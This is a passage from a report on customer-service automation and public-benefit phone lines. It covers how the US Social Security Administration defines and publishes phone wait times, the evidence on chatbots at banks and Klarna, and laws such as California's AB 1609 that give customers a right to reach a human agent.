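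In October 2023, version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines added a criterion called Accessible Authentication. At level AA, which most laws use, a site may not require people to remember a password, copy out a code or solve a puzzle to log in unless it offers another method or some help, such as letting a password manager fill in the password. Level AA still permits tests in which people pick out objects in pictures, such as traffic lights. Only the strictest level, AAA, removes that exception. The criterion applies only to logging in, so a site can still put a puzzle in front of a contact form.

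The European Accessibility Act, an EU directive that took effect on 28 June 2025, covers consumer services such as banking, online shopping, e-books and phone contracts, along with products such as cash machines. Websites and apps for these services must be "perceivable, operable, understandable and robust". The rules also apply to how banks and online shops identify their customers, including a bank's selfie check. Service firms with fewer than ten staff and low turnover are exempt, and larger firms can argue that a change would be a disproportionate burden. Some older equipment can stay in use for years. A separate EU directive from 2016 covers welfare agencies' websites.

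The Act requires help desks to give information about accessibility in accessible forms, but only where a firm already has a help desk. It does not give customers a general right to speak to a person.

In 2024 the US Department of Justice required state and local governments to make their websites and apps, including any that contractors provide, meet the accessibility standard WCAG 2.1 at level AA. Four days before the first deadline of 24 April 2026, the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gave governments serving 50,000 people or more until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until 26 April 2028. Universities and advocates for small governments had complained about cost and a shortage of skilled staff. The department conceded that it had overestimated what governments could manage, according to Reed Smith's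 *DOJ extends digital accessibility compliance dates under Title II of the ADA*.

Version 2.1 dates from 2018, so the American rule does not include the criterion on logging in. It also exempts password-protected documents about an individual, as Reed Smith notes. That exemption seems to cover a PDF letter in a claimant's account explaining why a benefit has stopped, although the Americans with Disabilities Act still requires agencies to communicate effectively with disabled people. The web rule does not cover phone menus either, but an older regulation under the same Act requires governments' automated phone systems to work for relay callers.

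Private companies have no equivalent federal standard for their websites. The Justice Department's work on one is on hold indefinitely, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Extends ADA Title II Website Accessibility Deadlines for Governmental Entities* (2026). Disabled customers can still sue under the general ban on discrimination, but without a written standard, each case may become an argument over what counts as an accessible site.

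The new deadline also creates a problem for Medicaid. States that begin removing people under the work requirement in January 2027 may ask them to prove their hours or exemption through a portal that does not have to meet the web standard until almost four months later. Some people who are exempt as medically frail will have to use that portal to claim the exemption.

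## Surveys, complaints and organisations' own service figures

An organisation can log every contact with its phone line or chatbot, so it holds far more evidence than interviewers could collect. It also decides which totals to publish and how to define them. The US Social Security Administration is a good example of how much those choices matter, because its inspector general has recalculated its phone figures from the underlying call data, and Senate staff and reporters have made their own test calls.

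### Three figures for one year

In October 2026 the Social Security Administration said that the average speed of answer on its national 800 number was 5.6 minutes in fiscal 2026, down from 28 minutes in fiscal 2024, and that automated systems handled 40% of calls (Newsroom America, *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). But in June the agency had given the 2024 figure as 34 minutes (Social Security Administration, 2026), and its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, had cited a high of 42 minutes to Congress (Government Executive, *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony*, 2026).

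All three figures come from fiscal 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024, but they cover different parts of it.

| Average speed of answer | Period |
|---|---|
| 42 minutes | November 2023, the worst month |
| 34 minutes | October 2023 to April 2024 |
| 28 minutes | All of fiscal 2024 |
| 12 minutes | September 2024 |
| 30 minutes | January 2025 |
| 15 minutes | All of fiscal 2025 |
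| 8.4 minutes | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| 5.6 minutes | All of fiscal 2026 |
| 0.6 minutes | July 2026 |

The 34-minute figure comes from a table that the Social Security Administration sent to the Senate. Only seven months of data were ready for fiscal 2026, so the agency compared them with the same seven months two years earlier. That comparison was fair, but the June press release labelled the figure simply "2024". In August the Social Security Administration (2026) again gave 34 minutes as the fiscal 2024 figure and compared it, unfairly, with July 2026 alone. The agency's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027* gives the full-year average as 27.6 minutes, which the October statement rounded to 28.

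The improvement is large from any starting point, but the table matters for deciding who deserves the credit. The average had already dropped to 12 minutes before the change of administration, then climbed back to 30 in January 2025, four months before Bisignano took office.

The agency has also announced how much time it has saved the public, but those totals are harder to follow. It put the saving at nearly 40 million hours in June, nearly 50 million in August and 200 million in October, the last for fiscal 2025 alone. Staff answered 33 million calls that fiscal year, about 12.6 minutes faster on average than the year before, which saved about 7 million hours. The rest would have to come from shorter office waits and online services. The agency did not show its calculation in the June and August statements.

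### What average speed of answer counts

If a caller asks for a person and the expected wait is more than five minutes, the SSA's phone system offers a callback. The SSA measures the wait from the caller's request until an employee answers or the caller accepts a callback. The average counts anyone who accepts the first offer as having waited zero minutes, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

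In fiscal 2025, 23.8 million callers got their answer through a callback and only 9.3 million by holding. The callbacks took 109 minutes to arrive on average. The people who held waited 59 minutes, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). A rough calculation gives the average both ways:

- counting callbacks as zero: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 0) ÷ 33.1 = about 17 minutes
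- counting the wait for a callback: (9.3 × 59 + 23.8 × 109) ÷ 33.1 = about 95 minutes

The 17 minutes is close to the 15 the agency reported. Neither version describes the burden well. Someone waiting for a callback can cook dinner more freely than someone on hold, so 95 minutes of waiting is not 95 minutes of lost time. But the caller has to stay reachable, and the agency cancels any callback it has not made by the end of the day.

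The inspector general concluded that the published figures were accurate in the sense that the agency had applied its own definition correctly. The Social Security Administration (2025) presented this as confirmation of its progress. An earlier draft of the audit had included a "total wait time" that counted callbacks, but someone removed it before publication, according to Government Executive, citing The Washington Post. Romig and O'Connor (2026) report in *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a paper from the research institute CBPP, that the deleted monthly figures ranged from 45 minutes to two hours. In an article on the Office of Rep. Larson's website, Bisignano defends the agency's method by saying, "We measure it the same way every industry does".

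In March 2025 the Social Security Administration began publishing hold times and callback times, but by July both had gone from its website. Its commissioner, Frank Bisignano, told Congress that if people saw a wait of an hour and a half, "people are going to be discouraged and not call", according to USA Today's *How long will you wait for Social Security help?* (2025). That may be true of some callers, but others would have used the figures to choose a quieter time to call.

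The 0.6-minute average for July 2026 is therefore hard to interpret. If nobody needed a callback, callers waited an average of 36 seconds. If nine in ten callers accepted one, the rest could have waited six minutes each and the average would still be 0.6 minutes, however long the callbacks took. The first reading has some support, because the system offers callbacks only when queues are long and the agency reports that nobody has got a busy signal for months. But the most recent callback time made public was 62 minutes, for September 2025.

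### Test calls

Staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat and a critic of the agency's leadership, called the 800 number every hour from 12 to 20 June 2025. More than half of their 50 calls never reached a person, mostly because the line dropped while they were on hold. The average wait was 102 minutes. USA Today reporters also waited more than an hour each time they called.

The sample was small, at 50 calls over nine days, and the senator was looking for a problem. In the inspector general's data for that June, the average hold was 64.5 minutes, well below the figure from the senator's staff but nearly five times the official 13.3 minutes.

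The 2026 service has had less independent testing. Richtman (2026), who heads a campaign group for Social Security recipients, told Congress in June that he had called the number and hung up after more than 40 minutes on hold. One call proves little, but a wait that long would have been unusual if the average for May was really under five minutes. His call would not have affected the average, because the agency leaves out people who hang up.

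### Callers who never reach anyone

About 25 million of the 94 million calls to the agency in fiscal 2025 ended without service. Some callers gave up on hold, some missed three callback attempts, some never got the callback they had asked for, and some heard a message telling them to ring later. Those who gave up on hold had typically waited 22 to 38 minutes, depending on the month. The agency's answer rate rose from 48% in the seven months to April 2025 to 75% in the same months a year later.

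Callers who stay in the automated system are harder to classify. The inspector general's audit counts a call as handled by automation when the system gives an answer or completes a task and the caller does not go on to an employee. Between May and September 2025, another 3.8 million people hung up in the automated system before it did either. A person who hears an answer to the wrong question and then hangs up therefore seems to count as served. That may well have happened to people like John McGing, who asked about overpayments and got only canned replies.

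The agency offers a survey after calls with staff, but not to callers who dealt only with the automated system. In fiscal 2025, 87% of those who responded said the agency had resolved their issue on first contact. The agency also reviews transcripts of automated calls and takes comments through its website, but a caller who gave up in frustration has to go online to report it.

Interviews with disability advocates suggest that one reason people get stuck in Social Security's automated phone system is that it asks them to say why they are ringing and often misunderstands the reply. The interviews come from a study published by the disability rights organisation DREDF and described in Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026). The study recommends hiring enough staff to meet demand instead of relying on automation. Advocates see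 the difficult cases, so their accounts are a poor guide to how often the system fails a caller who only wants a replacement Medicare card.

The 40% figure also depends on which calls are included. In the seven months to April 2026, automation served 13.2 million of the 48.3 million calls to the 800 number, or 27%. It served 37% of the calls that got any service, so the agency's "nearly 40 percent" in June probably left out callers who got none. The claim that the agency served 65% more callers in fiscal 2025 depends on how it counted them. Until April 2025 it counted each automated response as a separate call, so a person who asked the machine two questions counted twice. Of the year's 34.7 million automated calls, 24.7 million fall in the seven months to April. A new law on pensions also made those months unusually busy, so double counting may explain only part of the high total.

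### Moving staff to the phones

Automation is only one reason for the faster answers. The inspector general credits a new phone platform and changes in staffing. The monthly figures show the effect of staffing. The number of employees available for the 800 number fell from about 4,700 to 4,050 between October 2024 and June 2025. In July the agency began sending about 1,000 field office employees a day to answer calls, and the average speed of answer fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 in a month.

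Employees who answer phones cannot serve visitors on the same day. By June 2026 the Social Security Administration had moved about 2,500 field office employees to phone work, after losing more than 7,000 employees overall, Government Executive reports. In February it also put staff who normally process benefits on the phones after three hours' training, according to Nextgov's *Social Security is directing employees who normally process benefits to answer phones* (2026). Some of them usually handled only retirement claims or only disability claims.

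The agency's own table shows some of what was lost as a result. Staff on the 800 number served 40% more callers in the seven months to April 2026 than two years earlier, but field office staff served 20% fewer. Across both, the number of callers who reached a person rose by about 12%. The agency made this gain with a much smaller workforce, but it is far smaller than the headline figure suggests.

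It is less clear whether other work suffered. Romig and O'Connor report that pending disability hearings rose by more than 73,000, to nearly 344,000, between January 2025 and February 2026. Yet the agency's table shows that fewer initial disability claims were waiting than two years earlier, and that the backlog at its processing centres was 7% smaller. Average waits in field offices fell from 30 minutes to 21.

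Some of the temporary reassignments are now becoming permanent. On 4 December 2026, Federal News Network's *Hundreds of SSA employees facing permanent, forced reassignments* reported that the agency had ordered the moves to improve its phone service, and that the employees were worried about beneficiaries and morale. GovExec had reported in July 2025 that managers told the union some reassignments could be permanent. If the phone system had replaced as much staff work as its 40% share implies, the agency would have had less need to reassign staff.

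### Banks and their bots

In June 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator that protects customers of banks and lenders, published *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*. The Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. Drawing partly on complaints, it described customers who got stuck in repetitive loops, got wrong answers or could not reach staff. It also warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot failed to recognise that a customer was disputing a charge.

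Complaints, like lawsuits, show what can go wrong but not how often. A customer who could not get past a chatbot may not know that the regulator exists, and so may never complain to it.

The bureau announced in August 2024 that it would work on rules against chatbots that waste customers' time. It had not issued any such rules by the time the Trump administration halted most of its work in early 2025. In June 2026, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, an analysis of a state customer service bill, described federal efforts in this area as unsuccessful so far.

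Klarna, the payments company, said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It claimed that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied as with staff, and that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the bot, and by late 2025 credited it with the work of 853 agents.

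The 2024 announcement gave no sign of a fall in quality, but the averages may still have been correct. If two-thirds of chats are simple and go well, a company's average can look good while customers with disputed payments fare worse than before.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, reversed its decision faster. In July 2025 it announced 45 job cuts, saying that a new voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that call volumes were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised, kept the jobs and admitted that it had not considered everything relevant. Both accounts could be true, because a bot can take 2,000 calls a week while the total grows by more. The bank needed to count the calls that still reached staff and how long each took.

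### What people say they want

The California committee wrote in its analysis of customer service chatbots that "everybody hates them", but the surveys it cites support a weaker claim. It reports that 70% of Americans find it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff, citing a study by Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling organisation. The committee took this figure from a trade news article and gives neither the sample size nor the full question. The figure also concerns phone systems, many of which don't use AI.

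The other survey comes from Ori Faran, who runs Callvu, a company that sells software for digital customer service and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Callvu questioned 594 consumers in 2024, and 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a live person than use an AI assistant at once. Of that 81%, 12% would wait more than five minutes but less than eleven, and 16% would wait eleven or more. So about 23% of the whole sample would wait longer than five minutes, and the rest would use the AI assistant or wait five minutes at most. The survey also found that 57% thought AI assistants existed mainly to save money or eliminate jobs.

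The bill's sponsor is a district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre workers. The legislature heard about consumers' wishes from groups with jobs or sales at stake, though that does not make the surveys wrong.

In a larger survey with similar results, Gartner, a research and advisory firm, asked 5,728 customers in December 2023, and 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their biggest worry was that it would become harder to reach a person. The result reflects general attitudes to this use of AI, and respondents did not have to choose between using a bot immediately and waiting an hour for a person.

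People's reports of a particular contact are more useful than their general opinions of AI, because someone can dislike chatbots and still have had a good result from the last one, or say that AI is fine and have lost a refund because of it. Kagan and colleagues' survey asked about particular contacts and found that chatbots solved far fewer problems than staff did. Even these reports rely on memory, and a customer may believe that a bot solved a problem until the refund fails to arrive.

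### What a rising containment rate can mean

Preference surveys and answer times do not show whether an automated system solves people's problems. Companies often use the containment rate instead, which is the share of contacts that never reach staff. This rate can rise because the system solves more problems or because more people give up.

In this invented example, 10,000 people a month contact a benefits agency because their payment has stopped. The containment rate rises from 50% to 70% in both versions of the example. In the first, the agency gives the bot access to case files, so the bot can explain and restart more of the stopped payments. In the second, the agency hides the option to speak to staff. Staff solve every problem that reaches them. The table tracks each person from their first contact.

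| | Before | Better bot | Hidden staff option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contained by the bot | 5,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Problem solved by the bot | 4,000 | 6,200 | 4,000 |
| Contact the agency again | 600 | 480 | 1,400 |
| Give up with the problem unsolved | 400 | 320 | 1,600 |

The agency's staff costs fall equally in both versions. The difference would show up first in repeat contacts, which fall by a fifth with the better bot and more than double when the agency hides its staff. The count has to cover every channel and a long enough period, because someone who fails with the bot on Monday may write a letter, visit an office or notice only on payday three weeks later that nothing has changed.

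Counts of repeat contacts still leave out the 1,600 people who give up, and only claims records would show them. If more people who contacted the bot let their claims lapse, and wage or medical records suggest that they still qualified, the bot is probably turning away people who should be paid. A rise in lapsed claims alone is weaker evidence, since some claimants find work and others were never eligible.

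Successful appeals show that the agency or its software made a mistake, but few people appeal. If the hidden option also makes appealing harder, successful appeals could fall while mistakes rise.

An organisation could check this directly by drawing a few hundred contained contacts at random each month, opening the case files and phoning the people. In the example, about 11% of the sampled contacts would turn out to be unsolved with the better bot and 43% with the hidden option. Three hundred cases would easily be enough to tell the two apart. The Social Security Administration keeps transcripts of its automated calls and could draw its sample from them.

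## Laws that give people a right to reach a human

An organisation that hides the option to speak to staff usually breaks no law. That is beginning to change for private companies. California's new law applies from 1 January 2027, and Spanish companies have until late December 2026 to prepare for theirs. Because these laws are so new, there is very little evidence of how they work in practice.

### Contact, review and disclosure

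News reports often confuse three kinds of law. A right to human contact lets someone reach a person instead of an automated system, or after using one. A right to human review lets someone have a person reconsider an automated decision. A duty to disclose only requires an organisation to tell people they are dealing with a machine.

Suppose a bank's software rejects a loan application and a chatbot tells the applicant. A right to contact lets the applicant talk to an employee, who may only be able to repeat the rejection. A right to review requires a person to reconsider the application, possibly without speaking to the applicant. A duty to disclose requires the bank to tell the applicant that the chatbot is a program, but does not change the decision.

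Whether a right to contact a human or a right to human review would help depends on what went wrong. John McGing, who got canned answers from Social Security's phone bot, needed to reach a person, while the people Michigan's software accused of fraud needed a person to review the accusations. Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt, but he did reach staff by phone and email, so a right to contact a human would have helped him little.

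### What California's law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026 (*Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January (PYMNTS, *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs*, 2026).

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationwide and protects customers whose account address is in California. Its rules apply to phone lines as well as chatbots. The law mostly excludes free services. PayPal's assistant offered Amy Pollick a person four times but never connected her to one. If her account was free, the law might not have protected her even as a Californian.

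During its normal customer service hours, a covered company must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every channel where it offers help. When a customer asks, the company must make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to an agent within 15 minutes
- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day, when an agent will call or connect

The company seems to make the choice. Pharmacies can instead return a call within one business hour. Once the customer reaches an agent, the company must try to keep each further wait under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail, and a company that has no phone line on 1 January does not have to open one. Some companies may respond by moving more of their human help to email.

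The law also requires companies to clearly disclose that a chatbot is a machine if a reasonable person is likely to be misled into thinking it is human. A 2018 California law had banned hidden bots only where the operator meant to deceive people in order to sell something or sway a vote. The Assembly's privacy committee pointed out that under AB 1609 the company's intention does not matter.

Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers cannot sue under it. The penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A company has made a good-faith effort if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed and intended to achieve compliance. Emergencies, outages and other events beyond its control excuse it.

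Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, welcomes the law but objects that it leaves out the worst offenders, including phone companies and utilities. However, phone and water companies are exempt only for services covered by specified state utility rules, and only while they comply with those rules. Electricity and gas suppliers have no exemption of their own. Doctorow is right that the law exempts credit reporting agencies and hospitals' dealings with patients, including billing. Airlines may argue that they are exempt too, because a 1978 federal law bars states from regulating airline services.

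### From five minutes to a good-faith effort

The office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur (2026) announced California's AB 1609 in January as a way to end "endless phone holds" and chatbot loops. Zbur, the bill's author, proposed that customers be able to reach a person within five minutes, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Lawmaker Proposes Guaranteed Access to Human Customer Service*. The legislature then amended the bill repeatedly, and CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) keeps the successive versions.

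| | March 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort within 15 minutes, or an appointment |
| Longest single hold | 5 minutes | 15 minutes, as a good-faith effort |
| Total hold | 10 minutes | One hour, as a good-faith effort |
| Hours | 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. every day | The company's customer service hours |
| Phone line | Compulsory for online sellers | Only the number of an existing line must be posted |
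| Complaints | Company must run a process for people who could not get help | No such duty |
| Attorney General | May write detailed rules | No such power |
| What triggers a penalty | A pattern or practice of violations | Any violation |

The legislature weakened the bill most in April, when it lengthened the time limits and added the words "good faith". The Assembly's privacy committee said this significantly reduced the burden on companies. But the April version also made one part of the bill stricter by letting prosecutors act on a single violation.

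Two smaller changes may matter as much as the minutes. The January outline would have required companies to track their own compliance, but that requirement was gone by March. In late June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the way to ask for a person still had to be "simple, clear, and conspicuous". The final law requires only that it be simple, and a system meets that requirement if it responds to commonly understood commands, prompts or menu choices. A company can therefore leave out the button, as long as typing "agent" works. Customers who don't think to type it may never learn that they could have reached a person.

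### The arguments for and against

Unions supporting the bill argued that chatbots get stuck in loops, give scripted answers and keep people away from work for hours, and that someone who cannot reach a pharmacist may suffer as a result. The sponsoring union, the Communications Workers of America, also warned that companies were using the technology to displace its members. A union can be right about customers while also protecting jobs, but the interests of workers and customers may conflict if a bot gets better at solving problems than hurried staff.

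The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition on behalf of banks, insurers, technology firms and others. CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) argues that time limits push agents to hurry, that companies need to put fraud and safety calls ahead of routine ones, and that some tasks, such as checking identity documents, work better online than by phone. It also warns that companies would have to staff for their busiest moments all the time and would pass the cost on to customers. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), written about the five-minute version, calls the limits too rigid and criticizes gaps in enforcement.

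The point about hurrying is a fair one, and a small invented example shows why. Ten agents who spend ten minutes on each call can take 60 calls an hour. If 90 people ring in the busiest hour, 30 are still waiting at the end of it, and the last of them waits half an hour. To bring that wait down to 15 minutes, the company can do any of the following:

- add two agents
- cut the average call to 8 minutes 20 seconds
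- book 15 of the 90 callers for a quieter time

Managers who refuse to hire may well shorten calls instead. But the legislature adopted the option of an appointment, which addresses much of the Chamber's complaint about staffing for peak demand.

The Chamber won several other points, including a test of residence based on the account address and explicit excuses for outages and power shutoffs. It did not get lower fines, a chance to correct a violation before paying, the exclusion of prospective customers from the bill, or a rule requiring customers to let the bot try first. Internet Works, another industry group, objected that the bill would force phone support on everyone and cover free services, but the final text does neither. BSA's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026) still opposed the bill in late August because it might cover software sold to other businesses, although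 the bill exempts channels reserved for business customers.

Doctorow replies to the companies that customers will freely choose their chatbots if they are any good. Kagan and colleagues' finding of gatekeeper aversion casts some doubt on this, because it suggests that even a company with a good bot would get more requests for staff than it thinks necessary.

### A narrower law on food delivery

California already had a law of this kind for food delivery platforms. AB 578 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Morehouse's *Automation, Refunds, and Rights to a Human* (2026). According to CalMatters' *AB 578* (2025), platforms must have a conspicuous feature for contacting a natural person, and may put an automated system first only if they promptly connect the customer to someone when that system cannot deal with the problem.

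AB 578 gives a weaker right to contact than AB 1609, because the customer has to go through the bot and the company is well placed to judge whether the bot has failed. It also sets no specific deadline, only "promptly". But it does require the platform to refund the full price and the tip if the food never arrives or the order is wrong, unless the customer was at fault or there is evidence of fraud. For a partly filled order, the platform can charge only for what arrived.

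According to *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan Introduces AB 578 to Strengthen Consumer Protections* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2025), many platforms had offered partial credit towards a later order while keeping service fees and tips. Reaching an agent quickly would have been little help if the agent could offer only that credit, but under AB 578 the agent can give a refund.

### The federal bill

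The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, a bill by Democrat Ruben Gallego and Republican Jim Justice, is, as written, stricter than AB 1609. Any business that uses AI for customer service would have to disclose it at the start of each contact and tell customers they have a right to reach a person. On request, the business would have to transfer the customer "immediately" to a human agent in the United States. The bill has no revenue threshold, no appointment option, and no provision for small firms whose agents are all busy.

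The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, would enforce it. Each business would have to certify to the commission every year whether it had complied, so the commission would at least know which businesses to question. AB 1609 has no such requirement.

The bill would also create a public list of employers that move call centres abroad and bar them from federal grants and guaranteed loans for up to five years. GovInfo's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) records no action since the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on 29 July 2025. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

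### Europe's separate rules

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

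A loan refusal or a cancelled benefit would normally count, but a poor answer from a chatbot would not. The rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the European data protection authorities' guidance, an organisation cannot avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software produces, much as Cigna allegedly did with its doctors. Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision must be meaningfully involved. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another gap when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

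In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that takes a similar approach to employment. SB 947 would prohibit employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss staff (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). If an employer relied mainly on such a system, a human would have to corroborate its output. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September.

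The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to contact, but it binds only intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and web hosts. Article 12 requires them to offer a quick electronic way to get in touch that does not rely solely on automated tools, but sets no time limit. A separate article gives a limited right to review by requiring online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on users' complaints about removed posts or suspended accounts. These rules do not cover an online shop that sells only its own goods.

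Under an EU directive, a right to human intervention has applied to financial services sold at a distance since 19 June 2026. If a bank or insurer uses online tools such as chatbots to explain a product, the consumer can ask for a person before signing. After signing, the right exists only "in justified cases", so it helps someone who wants to understand a loan offer more than someone disputing a charge a year later. Some press reports wrongly described it as a right for every online shopper, possibly because the directive's other main change, a button for withdrawing from contracts made online, does cover ordinary shopping.

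Spain has gone further than the EU. Its customer service law of December 2025 forbids companies from relying only on answering machines or similar automated means, and gives customers a right to personal attention when they ask for it. The law covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, water and telecommunications, which have until late December 2026 to adapt. It sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes. Inspectors can check this against phone system records, which makes it easier to verify than California's good-faith requirement.

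The EU's AI Act adds a duty, starting in August 2026, to tell people who deal directly with an AI system that it is one, unless this is obvious. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission also proposed a consumer protection law, the Digital Fairness Act, and a companion directive. Neither will give consumers any rights unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

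The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What it gives people | Who must comply | Does it bind benefits agencies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1609 (California) | Contact, disclosure | Companies with revenue over $500 million | No |
| AB 578 (California) | Contact after the bot fails, refunds | Food delivery platforms | No |
| Keep Call Centers in America bill | Contact, disclosure | For-profit businesses, if Congress passes it | No |
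| GDPR, Article 22 | Review of significant decisions | Organisations that decide solely by computer | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Contact, some review | Online intermediaries | No |
| EU rules on distance financial services | Contact, mostly before signing | Firms selling financial services at a distance | No |
| Spain's customer service law | Contact | Large companies and suppliers of basic services | No |
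| AI Act, disclosure rule | Disclosure | Suppliers of AI systems that deal with people | Yes, through their suppliers |

### Public agencies

None of the contact rules in the table would have helped the people in Indiana, Arkansas or Nebraska. The law is therefore weakest where people cannot switch to another provider. One likely reason is that legislators can make a company pay for more agents but would have to fund a benefits office's agents from the public budget. The federal bill mentions government call centres only to require that contractors do the work in the United States and that the Labor Department report on jobs lost to AI.

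People on benefits have much stronger rights to review. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, and Medicaid members can also ask for a hearing. But a hearing comes after a decision has gone wrong, so it does not help someone who needs to know which form to send. People who cannot get through to the office may also not learn about the hearing in time.

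In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR covers public agencies, but a national law can let them make decisions by computer if it includes suitable safeguards. France's Constitutional Council accepted such a law in 2018, partly because an agency must answer challenges to its automated decisions without relying on the algorithm alone.

French debates about human contact have focused on procedures that exist only online. The Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, has argued for years that people should always have another way to deal with the state. In June 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled on the online system that foreigners had to use to apply for residence permits. It held that the government could make an online procedure compulsory, but that in this case it had to provide support and, for people who still could not manage, an alternative. The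 ruling does not let people choose a counter simply because they would find it easier.

The Dutch debate grew out of a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as childcare benefit fraudsters. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021. Critics blamed rigid rules and software, and also officials whom parents could not reach or persuade. Since January 2026, Dutch administrative law has required public bodies to give appropriate support to people who deal with them. This is broader than a right to a phone call, since it can include help with a form, but it is also vaguer, so an agency could argue that a help page and a library volunteer are enough.

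### Whether the person can change anything

A right to reach a human helps only if that person can act on the problem. AB 1609 defines a customer service agent as a natural person who provides customer service or support for the company, but it does not require that the agent have the power to give a refund or correct a record. The Chamber of Commerce asked legislators to clarify whether any live representative would be enough or only one able to resolve the issue. The final text does not specify, so on a plain reading any agent is enough.

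That still allows a two-tier complaints desk. The Indian call centre that Dukes and Zhu described, whose agents could not give refunds, would comply with AB 1609 if its agents answered quickly. The law's one-hour cap also covers the wait for a manager, which reduces one of the hassle costs in Dukes and Zhu's model but does not change the limit on what the first agent may offer. Doctorow writes that companies employ such agents so that customers have someone to get angry at.

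Reaching a human does not always solve the problem at public agencies either. Tess, the Universal Credit claimant whose employer had misreported her pay, reached people in several organisations, and none of them got her payment recalculated. The Norwegian applicant who spent 90 minutes at a terminal had spoken to two advisers.

Reaching a human is still useful. In Kagan and colleagues' survey, staff solved most problems, far more than chatbots did, even though people probably took the harder ones to staff. But the problems staff cannot solve probably include the expensive ones, because a firm has the most reason to limit what staff can do where it would have to pay out the most.

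Human review can also fail because a reviewer who sees only the software's figures has little basis for disagreeing with them. This may be why Michigan's staff approved many of the software's false fraud accusations. A requirement to "corroborate" a decision, as in SB 947, would help only if the reviewer had to look at evidence the software had not already processed.

### Whether anyone can enforce 15 minutes

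AB 1609 does not set the share of customers that a company has to connect within the time limit. A company that plans for a normal day and misses the limit on a bad one has probably made a good-faith effort, while one that plans for half its callers to wait an hour probably has not. Courts will have to decide the cases in between, and until then, without the Attorney General's power to write rules, companies will have little guidance.

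The appointment option also weakens the 15-minute limit, because a company could offer every caller a slot the next day and never connect anyone within 15 minutes. Social Security's average wait shows how this can make service look faster than it is, since it counts an accepted callback as no wait at all. A prosecutor would have to check whether agents kept the appointments as well as how fast they answered.

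Doctorow worries that customers cannot gather evidence, because California generally requires everyone's consent to record a call. That makes it harder to prove what an agent promised, but a customer can still document a delay with the phone's log of call lengths or a screenshot of a chat. Prosecutors can also demand the company's records. The larger difficulty is that no one has to compile those records into a compliance figure, so a prosecutor has to suspect a company before asking for them.

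Test calls could provide the suspicion. If a company connected 95% of callers in time, the chance that ten or more of 50 test calls missed the limit would be less than one in 5,000. A prosecutor's office could make 50 calls in about a week, much as Senator Warren's staff did with Social Security.

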